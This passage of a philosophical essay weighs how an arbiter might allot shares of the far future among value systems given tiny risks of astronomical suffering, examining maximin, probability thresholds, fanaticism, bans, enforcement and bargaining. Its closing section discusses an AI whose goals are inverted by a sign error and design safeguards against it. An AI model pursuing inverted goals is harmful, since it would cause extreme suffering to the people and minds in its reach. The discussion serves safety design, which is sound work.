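Restricting the principle to severe dangers doesn't help the arbiter much, since astronomical suffering is as severe as dangers get and both options risk it. The point about unequal risks is more useful. If granting a share is a hundred times as dangerous as leaving it empty, the arbiter should leave it empty. But an arbiter who reasons this way is comparing probabilities and has given up the veto.

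Another possible reply is to require stronger evidence before a danger counts. Turner and Hartzell see a dilemma here, because every risky activity triggers the principle if any hint of danger is enough, but too high a standard stops the principle from applying in the uncertain cases it was designed for. They also note that some precautions make harm less likely or less severe without ending the activity. So even an arbiter who was right to fear every value system would need a further reason to exclude them.

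Sunstein also tries to explain why strong precaution seems to give guidance when it doesn't. People often focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. They tend to believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. They also look at one problem at a time and overlook their solution's effects elsewhere. Each of these habits could make an empty galaxy look safer than it is. That is a reason to check the argument, though someone with all three habits might still be right.

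Ordinary caution is much milder than maximin. Most people, Sunstein says, would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble's average loss is 20 cents smaller, at $19.80. Someone who followed maximin would pay $1,979 to avoid the same gamble, because losing $1,979 is better than losing $1,980.

### Could the conclusion simply be true?

People may dislike the conclusion because it excludes them, but that is no evidence that it is false. Refusing almost everyone a galaxy is not obviously absurd, since nobody has one now and a sensible person could think that no group should ever control so much. The argument's reason for the refusal is hard to accept, though. Few people would object to refusing the humanists if they had a 1 in 3 chance of causing a disaster. Refusing them over a chance of one in a trillion looks ridiculous, but maximin requires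 refusal in both cases.

A rule can also be correct even if it condemns its own user. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case about it, and a judge who admits this is being consistent. Similarly, an arbiter could sincerely believe that nobody is fit to own a galaxy, and so refuse one. The objection does apply to arbiters who exclude everyone else and then keep a share for themselves.

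The veto's defenders can also say that when every option is forbidden, an arbiter can still choose the least bad violation. Someone who has promised to attend a funeral and to meet a friend for coffee at the same time must break one promise, but missing the coffee is not as bad as missing the funeral. In the example with alien newcomers, the veto forbids both granting and refusing the humanists' share, but refusing is the smaller violation because it is slightly less likely to end in disaster.

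Ranking violations answers the charge of paralysis, but the veto then makes no difference to what the arbiter does, because the ranking settles every choice. The veto's only remaining effect is that the arbiter does wrong whichever option they choose. Some people will find that fitting when the stakes are so terrible. An arbiter who ranks violations by their probability will act exactly like someone who minimises the probability of disaster, and will face the same objections.

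Another defence is that intuition is a poor guide to numbers like 10²⁵. Nobody can picture that many minds, and people make mistakes even when comparing a few hundred lives. Exclusion may seem absurd only because we can't imagine how much suffering it would prevent.

This is partly right, but the reductio does not depend on cases involving galaxies. Harsanyi's example involves one person and one flight. A defender could reply that a plane crash is the wrong kind of harm, because the strict rule applies only to extreme suffering. But a family's drive to the beach has a tiny chance of ending in a fire and burns like those of Dax Cowart, who thought that no happiness could make up for what he had been through. The children have not consented to this risk. Most people would still make the trip, even though it is wrong under a veto on any risk of such suffering, and also under a rule that minimises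 the risk, unless staying at home is at least as dangerous.

Someone who gives suffering absolute priority could consistently accept that the trip is wrong, but they could no longer attribute the strangeness of that conclusion to the size of the numbers. And if we should discount our sense that excluding the humanists is absurd because we distrust intuitions about vast numbers, we should be equally suspicious of the horror that makes astronomical suffering seem worth avoiding no matter what we give up.

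### A claim about value and a claim about choice

Step 2 offers two ways to judge a share. One is to say that suffering matters far more than happiness. This is a claim about *value*, and it helps to rank possible futures once we know what they contain. The other is to say that people should judge by the worst case, which is a claim about *choice* when nobody knows which future will come about. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* draws the distinction by pointing out that people usually choose between prospects that give each outcome some chance, rather than between final outcomes.

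It is easy to hold either claim without the other. Suppose Ruth thinks suffering matters 500 times as much as happiness, and chooses by expected value. Owen thinks they matter equally, and follows maximin. The humanists apply for a share, with their usual 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and a refused share is certain to stay empty. For Ruth, granting the share is worth

0.999 − 500 × 0.001 = 0.499,

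so she lets them in. Owen sees a worst case of −1 against a certain 0, and refuses. Ruth cares far more about suffering than Owen does, and she is the one who accepts the risk.

| Suffering weight | Decision by expected value | Decision by maximin |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Grant (worth 0.998) | Refuse |
| 500 | Grant (worth 0.499) | Refuse |
| 2,000 | Refuse (worth −1.001) | Refuse |

Owen's caution has no special connection with suffering, since he would also refuse a share whose worst possible outcome was a galaxy containing nothing but one mild headache, however wonderful the alternatives.

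The objections to Owen's rule therefore do not count against Ruth's values. Someone could agree with everything Harsanyi wrote about maximin and still believe that a day of agony outweighs a year of happiness.

An observer may find it hard to tell which claim is behind a refusal. Harsanyi discusses a similar problem with gamblers. Someone who pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000 is buying a ticket worth only $1 on average. Harsanyi thinks the purchase shows how much the prize matters to them, rather than a love of risk. They may need $1,000 very badly and hardly notice the loss of $5. Similarly, an arbiter who refuses a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster might be following a worst-case rule, or might think that disasters are more than 999 times as bad as successes are good.

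Further offers can distinguish between these explanations. If the arbiter accepts when the risk falls to 1 in 1,000,000, a finite weight explains the earlier refusal. If the arbiter still refuses at one in a trillion and at every smaller risk, no finite weight can explain it, and the arbiter is either giving suffering absolute priority or following maximin. A forced choice can show which. Suppose the arbiter must give a galaxy either to the humanists or to retributive order, whose chance of disaster is 1 in 10. An arbiter who gives suffering absolute priority will choose the humanists, while one who follows maximin will have no preference.

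## What can be done about worst cases short of excluding whole value systems?

An arbiter who gives up maximin can still take worst cases into account. The arbiter could keep a strict rule against astronomical suffering but apply it only to dangers above a certain probability. The arbiter could also refuse only the most dangerous applicants, restrict what anyone may do with a share, or let the applicants bargain.

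### Ignoring very small chances

Suppose the arbiter sets a threshold of 5 in 100,000, treats any chance of disaster at or below it as zero, and refuses everyone above it. The art collectors pass, at 1 in 100,000, and so does the suffering-focused view. The utilitarians fail, at 10 in 100,000, but would pass if the threshold were doubled.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who named this policy *Nicolausian discounting*, defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). People who always maximise expected utility will keep paying for tiny chances of enormous prizes, and Monton thinks they can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". He would treat those chances as zero, however large the prize.

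The trouble for the arbiter is that the ignored chances add up. If 1,000 value systems apply, each exactly at the threshold, and their disasters are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

With 100,000 applicants, the chance of a disaster is over 99%, even though the arbiter would have approved each application because its own risk was negligible.

Wilkinson makes a similar point against Monton in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020). Monton argues, in part, that people live only once and make too few decisions for a very unlikely gamble to pay off. That is reasonable for someone deciding about their own life. But how well the whole world goes depends on decisions by countless people, and a gamble that is very unlikely to pay off for any one of them may well pay off for somebody.

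The arbiter could apply the threshold to the total risk instead. The art collectors and the suffering-focused view would still pass, with a combined risk of 1.1 in 100,000. But the arbiter would have to decide which risks belong in the total. Suppose aliens in an unreachable galaxy have a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster there. If that counts, the art collectors push the total above the threshold and the arbiter must refuse them, though they have no effect on the aliens. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find that in every view unwilling to pursue tiny chances of vast gains, the best choice likewise comes to depend on distant events that nobody can influence.

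If the arbiter keeps judging applications one at a time, the humanists can easily get round the rule by dividing their galaxy into 20 provinces and applying for each separately. If the 1 in 1,000 risk divides evenly, each province carries a risk of 5 in 100,000 and passes. They could also describe their disaster as 20 different disasters, such as wars over different resources, each too unlikely to count. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories with thresholds inescapably depend on how someone divides the possibilities, and that ignoring even extremely remote ones makes it much harder to decide rationally.

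Beckstead and Thomas suggest a more careful version, *tail discounting*. It ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. An outcome counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that badly, or at least that well, is below the threshold. Renaming one disaster as 20 no longer helps the humanists, because all 20 are at the bottom of the ranking and their chances are counted together, but applying for 20 provinces still works. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of discounting small chances, including this one, either gives extreme weight to some tiny chances or leads to circular preferences.

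### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas also give a reason to expect trouble from any rule about tiny chances. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times bigger and the chance only 0.1% smaller, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but works less than once in 10²¹ times, and the person dies that night.

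Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choice is *reckless* or *timid*, unless it denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. A timid theory permits someone to turn down a slightly lower chance of winning a bigger prize, however much bigger the prize becomes.

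The story also works with suffering, which brings it closer to the arbiter's problem. A year of certain torment seems less bad than a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems less bad than a 99.8% chance of 100 years. Repeating this step implies that someone should accept a year of certain torment to avoid a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of a much longer one. Anyone who rejects this has to say that at some point a torment ten times as long would be no worse if it were 0.1% less likely. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is, if anything, less plausible here than in the happy version, because extra years of a bad life do not seem to become any less bad.

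Philosophers often call the reckless side *fanaticism*. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) states it for disasters as well as benefits. For disasters, it is the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. An arbiter who believes this and puts no limit on how bad a disaster could be will refuse a value system a share of the future over any chance of disaster, however small, if the disaster is big enough.

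Wilkinson defends fanaticism but admits that it looks strange. In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that are certain to save one life from malaria, or on research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Fanaticism favours the research. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this must be wrong, but doesn't trust it, because people are bad at thinking about small chances. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and many people regard an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

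These findings show that people ignore chances they ought to notice, but they are weaker evidence that anyone should care about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Some philosophers defend thresholds by arguing that nobody can measure probabilities exactly, so a decision rule must allow a small margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning would allow a margin around the threshold, then around the new threshold, and so on until people may ignore everything. The utilitarians could fairly ask the arbiter why 5 in 100,000 is within the margin and 10 in 100,000 isn't.

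Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to derive a boundary from *stochastic dominance*, so that nobody has to choose one. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Taken alone, granting the humanists a share does not dominate refusing it, because granting it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending below zero and refusing has none. But suppose the arbiter cares about the total value of the universe and is very unsure what that total is. Granting the share would then change the total by a relatively small amount, probably upward. If the uncertainty is wide enough, granting the share gives a better chance of reaching any given total.

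Tarsney shows that an option with a higher expected value always dominates if there is enough uncertainty about everything else, but that much more uncertainty is needed when the option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of something extreme. If the only case against an applicant were a one in a trillion chance of an unimaginable disaster, an arbiter might be permitted but not required to refuse. This answer seems sensible, though it makes the decision depend on how little the arbiter knows about the rest of the universe. Tarsney accepts that this dependence looks implausible at first, but defends it.

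An arbiter with a finite suffering weight has less need of a threshold. A share contains a limited amount of matter, so the devil can't keep multiplying the stakes, and at a weight of 2,000, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster lowers the value of a share by only 0.002. A threshold matters most to an arbiter who wants to keep an absolute rule and still admit somebody. Whom that arbiter admits depends on where the threshold is set, and there seems to be no good argument for any particular number.

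### Refusing only the clearly worst

People may agree more easily on which value systems are most dangerous than on how much danger is acceptable. The arbiter could rank the five value systems by risk and refuse them one at a time, starting with the riskiest.

| Value systems refused | Expected disasters among the rest | Successes given up per disaster avoided by the last refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
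| None | 0.101 | – |
| Retributive order | 0.0011 | 9 |
| Humanism as well | 0.00011 | 999 |
| Utilitarianism as well | 0.000011 | 9,999 |
| The art collectors as well | 0.000001 | 99,999 |
| All five | 0 | 999,999 |

The first refusal provides nearly all the benefit, and each later one sacrifices far more relative to the suffering it prevents. But the numbers in the last column are the same as the break-even weights, so the arbiter still needs a view about how much suffering matters to know where to stop.

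The most natural place to stop is after retributive order, where the table has its largest gap. Retributive order's risk is 100 times the humanists', while every other step is a factor of ten. If every estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the humanists' true risk could be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and the utilitarians' between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, so nobody could be sure which is more dangerous. Retributive order would still be at least as risky as the humanists.

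A gap is a weak reason for drawing a line, though, because whether retributive order is "clearly" the worst would depend on which other groups had applied. If a sixth group applied with a risk of 1 in 100, it would fill the gap, and each group's risk would be ten times that of the next. The humanists might then rank just below the new group, with no obvious place to stop excluding groups before reaching them.

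It might be better to draw the line by what the applicants want, since only retributive order aims at suffering. The philosopher Avishai Margalit draws a similar line for political deals. According to Wendt's *The limits of compromise* (2024), Margalit calls a compromise "rotten" if it helps maintain an inhuman regime, or if the other party undermines morality itself, as Hitler did. Margalit holds that people should never make rotten compromises and should judge all others on their merits.

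Even Margalit makes an exception. In the Second World War, Adolf Eichmann offered the Allies the lives of a million Hungarian Jews in return for 10,000 trucks for civilian use, and Margalit would not have considered it rotten to accept. Wendt concludes that Margalit's principle is a strong restriction that can be overridden when following it would have bad enough consequences, much like ordinary rules against lying or killing. An arbiter who follows Margalit would normally refuse retributive order a share, but that refusal would be open to question if it were likely to start a war that caused more suffering than the share would.

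The line could also exclude many people. Reducing Suffering notes that many Christians and Muslims have believed, and still believe, that eternal torment for unbelievers is part of divine justice. Believing that God will punish people is different from wanting to do it oneself, and plenty of believers would be horrified by a galaxy of torture chambers. Others want criminals to suffer, but only for a few years in an ordinary prison. A refusal aimed at "retributive order" would affect all of them, although only some would do what the arbiter fears, so it would be more precise to forbid the torture chambers.

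### Restricting what people do with a share

Suppose everyone may have a share of the future, but nobody may create minds that suffer severely, and inspectors check for violations. Suppose this ban cuts every value system's chance of disaster a thousandfold and reduces the value of a successful share by 1%, from 1 to 0.99. The chance of disaster then falls to 1 in 10,000 for retributive order and 1 in 1,000,000 for the humanists. Without the ban, three of the five value systems fail at a suffering weight of 50,000.

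| Value system | Value of a share without the ban | Value with the ban |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retributive order | −4,999 | −4.0 |
| Common-sense humanism | −49 | 0.94 |
| Classical utilitarianism | −4.0 | 0.985 |
| Collectors of inanimate art | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Suffering-focused view | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With the ban, only retributive order fails. The thousandfold cut in risk is an invented figure, but the others would pass with a much weaker ban. If the ban's downsides stayed the same, the utilitarians would need their risk cut about fivefold and the humanists about fiftyfold. Retributive order would need a roughly 5,000-fold cut, and its members would have the strongest reason to cheat because the ban forbids part of what they want.

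Most people might lose little from the restriction. Tomasik suggests that some lovers of wild nature would be content with lifelike robot animals that lose consciousness before something eats them, or with simulated ecosystems that leave out the pain. In another of his examples, a robotics company trains its robots with a very effective method that makes them suffer, and campaigners want to ban it. The two sides agree that the company may use the method only if it can show an ethics committee a clear need, so most of the suffering stops and the company keeps the uses it values most. Many countries regulate animal experiments in a similar way.

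The restriction sacrifices much more if nobody can tell which minds are suffering. Inspectors could count animals or search for torture chambers, but they couldn't see whether a computer program was suffering, and experts disagree about when a program would feel anything. A cautious legislature might therefore ban all digital minds. If the ban prevented 99% of the good the utilitarians could do, their share would still pass at a weight of 50,000, but its value would fall from 0.985 to 0.005. They might reasonably say that the arbiter had excluded them without admitting it. Forethought similarly worries that under majority rule, a majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

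A maximin arbiter would be as indifferent to the ban as to the humanists' safeguard, unless it removed the risk completely.

### Who would enforce the ban?

A ban across galaxies is hard to enforce because messages take millions of years to arrive. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives sent from the edge as radio signals would take 55 million years to reach it, and its decisions would take as long to get back. Ignoring the expansion of space, a trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds of talks. That is plenty of time to agree on a constitution, but the congress would be too slow to rescue anyone. If someone on the edge started torturing minds today, the victims would wait 110 million years for a response.

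The congress could send inspectors to live in each galaxy, but Tomasik asks what would stop the locals from destroying them. He thinks it might work better to give every galaxy a balanced mixture of factions that keep each other in check. But one faction might wipe out the rest, and the other galaxies might never find out or might be unable to do anything about it. Alternatively, everyone could agree on a single compromise package before expansion starts and send it everywhere. Nobody could then cheat by grabbing extra territory, but the agreement would have to survive in minds that keep learning and changing for billions of years.

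A single powerful enforcer would be simpler but could also be a disaster. This danger does not by itself count against the ban, because excluding people also takes an enforcer, to guard the empty galaxies. Suppose the arbiter refuses retributive order and must choose between banning suffering in the other four shares and keeping them empty. Either choice requires an enforcer with enough power to ruin all four. If the two enforcers are equally likely to go wrong, the ban adds only about one expected disaster in a million and saves nearly four shares' worth of good. Keeping the shares empty would be better only if the suffering weight were above about 3.6 million.

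But enforcing the ban may be more dangerous than guarding a border, because an enforcer has to look inside homes, computers and perhaps minds, and has billions of potential victims within reach. At a weight of 50,000, the ban stops being worthwhile if the enforcer's chance of going wrong is higher than the guard's by more than about 1 in 50,000, a difference too small for anyone to measure.

An enforcer could also do harm without malice by interpreting the ban too broadly. Because "severe suffering" is vague, a strict enforcer might extend the ban from torture to risky sports, then to childbirth, and then to any life in which somebody might fall badly ill. An enforcer who agreed with Ajantaival that one involuntary pain makes a blissful world worse than no world at all would have a reason to extend it that far. The ban would then amount to excluding whole value systems. Appeals and fixed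 limits would help, and so would giving the job to several factions that do not share the enforcer's views, though this would also make it easier for them to overlook real cruelty.

### Bargaining with people who want to expand

Unlike the arbiter, real people who worry about future suffering can't refuse anyone a galaxy, and Tomasik thinks they should offer a deal instead. They would let other people settle space, and in return those people would take stronger precautions against suffering, which might include not spreading wildlife to other planets and not running simulations that contain suffering.

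Tomasik proposes cooperating with supporters of space settlement even though he thinks settlement will probably increase suffering. He expects someone to keep developing the technology whatever its opponents do, and thinks only extreme measures could stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign against settlement has a 1% chance of success and would prevent all the suffering settlement would bring, while an offer of cooperation has a 50% chance of acceptance and would prevent half of it. In expectation, the campaign prevents 1% of the suffering and the offer 25%. The offer would still prevent more than the campaign if its chance of acceptance were only 3%.

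The deal also protects its supporters in case they are wrong about space settlement. Tomasik gives a 30% chance that settlement would reduce suffering overall even without any compromise. In that case, a successful campaign against settlement would make things worse, while the precautions would still do some good.

Tomasik also appeals to tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held between computer programs playing a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The best programs never betrayed first, but retaliated when the other side did. He recommends the same approach to people who want to reduce suffering. They should cooperate first, and withdraw their help for a while if others ignore their concerns. They also have to avoid being despised by everyone, because nobody would then listen to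 their ideas about safety.

Bargains reflect power, so a small movement cannot expect much from this approach. Tomasik compares a young movement deciding when to bargain to a start-up deciding whether to sell. In 2010 Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google, and by 2012 it was worth less than that. A movement that expects to grow should hold out for better terms, but it may be wrong about its prospects.

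The proposal is also hard to accept for people who give suffering absolute priority, because they seem to have nothing they can trade. Wendt describes the philosopher Simon May's view that people should compromise on racial equality only to achieve more of it later. Applying the same view to suffering suggests how these people could take part. They could let the humanists settle a galaxy, with all the risk involved, if the humanists' precautions would prevent more suffering elsewhere, but not in exchange for money, art or a quiet life.

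### Sharing the same resources

Some bargains are easy because both sides can have nearly everything they want. Forethought calls two views *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Its example is a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. If they divide a galaxy equally, each gets half of what it wants, but each might get 90% if they instead build one society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

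The suffering-focused view is unusually easy to combine with others in this way. People who hold it don't need their own galaxy and don't mind who lives in one, as long as nobody there suffers. A humanist galaxy without severe suffering would satisfy them almost as well as an empty one, and would presumably satisfy the humanists too. Forethought expects the same kind of deal to work for digital minds. Even if most people care little about these minds' welfare, a minority that does care could trade for large improvements, provided those improvements take few resources.

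Other combinations are harder. The art collectors want galaxies with nobody in them, so the humanists can't move in, though the two groups could take different galaxies. Supporters of retributive order want some people to suffer, which they cannot have in a galaxy that also satisfies the suffering-focused view. They might accept something in exchange, but probably not money. Tomasik cites research showing that when people hold a value sacred, offering to pay them makes them less willing to give way. They are more willing to concede if the other side gives up something sacred too.

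Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing in the world but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because nobody can worship both gods at once. Two groups of utilitarians could have the same problem if they both wanted to fill every galaxy with happiness but disagreed about which kind of mind is happiest, because neither would see much value in what the other built.

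### Agreements against threats

Bargaining between powerful groups also makes threats possible. If executed threats that use 1% of all resources are enough to cancel out everything good in the future, an agreement that cuts that share to 0.1% would save about 90% of the future's value. The agreement would be worth having even if enforcing it used 5% of all resources.

Forethought thinks that very advanced AI could make contracts almost impossible to break, which would remove one obstacle to such an agreement. Forethought is less sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that the system would last. People who expect to gain from making threats, as the art collectors might, have little reason to sign.

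The parties would also need to agree on what counts as a threat. If Tomasik's suffering reducers stop cooperating because others have ignored them, the others may feel threatened. Forethought's example of Alice and Bob suggests testing whether one party leaves the other with a worse world than if the first had never existed. Alice does this when she threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays, whether he pays or not. By contrast, someone who only stops helping leaves the other side about where it would have been without them. The test is hard to apply to groups that have lived together for centuries, because nobody knows what the world would have been like without one of them.

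### Goals that one error cannot invert

The precaution against an AI that inverts its maker's values is an engineering one, since no treaty protects against it. Yudkowsky proposes "separation from hyperexistential risk", which means keeping the design of a powerful AI system far from any design that would bring about a fate worse than death. No single error, such as a missing minus sign, should be enough to turn the first design into the second.

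The essay on Reducing Suffering suggests sanity checks and having independent teams each write out the system's goals. Suppose three teams each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the sign wrong, and the system acts only if all three versions agree. If the errors are independent, the chance of an inverted goal is 1 in a billion, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000,000 that Tomasik calculated for someone who cares only about suffering. But if there is even a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three teams make the same mistake, perhaps because they copied the same faulty template, the risk is 100 times that limit.

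Separation would therefore need more than repeated checking. Designers could give a system a narrow task and leave out any full description of what people love and hate, so that inverting its goals would not make it pursue the things they hate. They could also make the system avoid something harmless above all else, such as a particular pattern of tiles. A system with inverted goals would then cover its galaxy with those tiles instead of torturing anyone. That would waste the galaxy, but it is a far better worst case. However, a system working normally might sacrifice people to prevent a few tiles, unless its designers made sure it would almost never encounter the pattern.

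Tomasik thinks research on avoiding such near misses is probably a better use of effort than trying to change how much work goes into giving AI human values. For the arbiter, this research would reduce one part of the risk in every share that depends on such an AI. It would do nothing about cruel owners, neglected workers or threats, so the humanists' figure of 1 in 1,000 would fall by at most the part that came from inverted goals.
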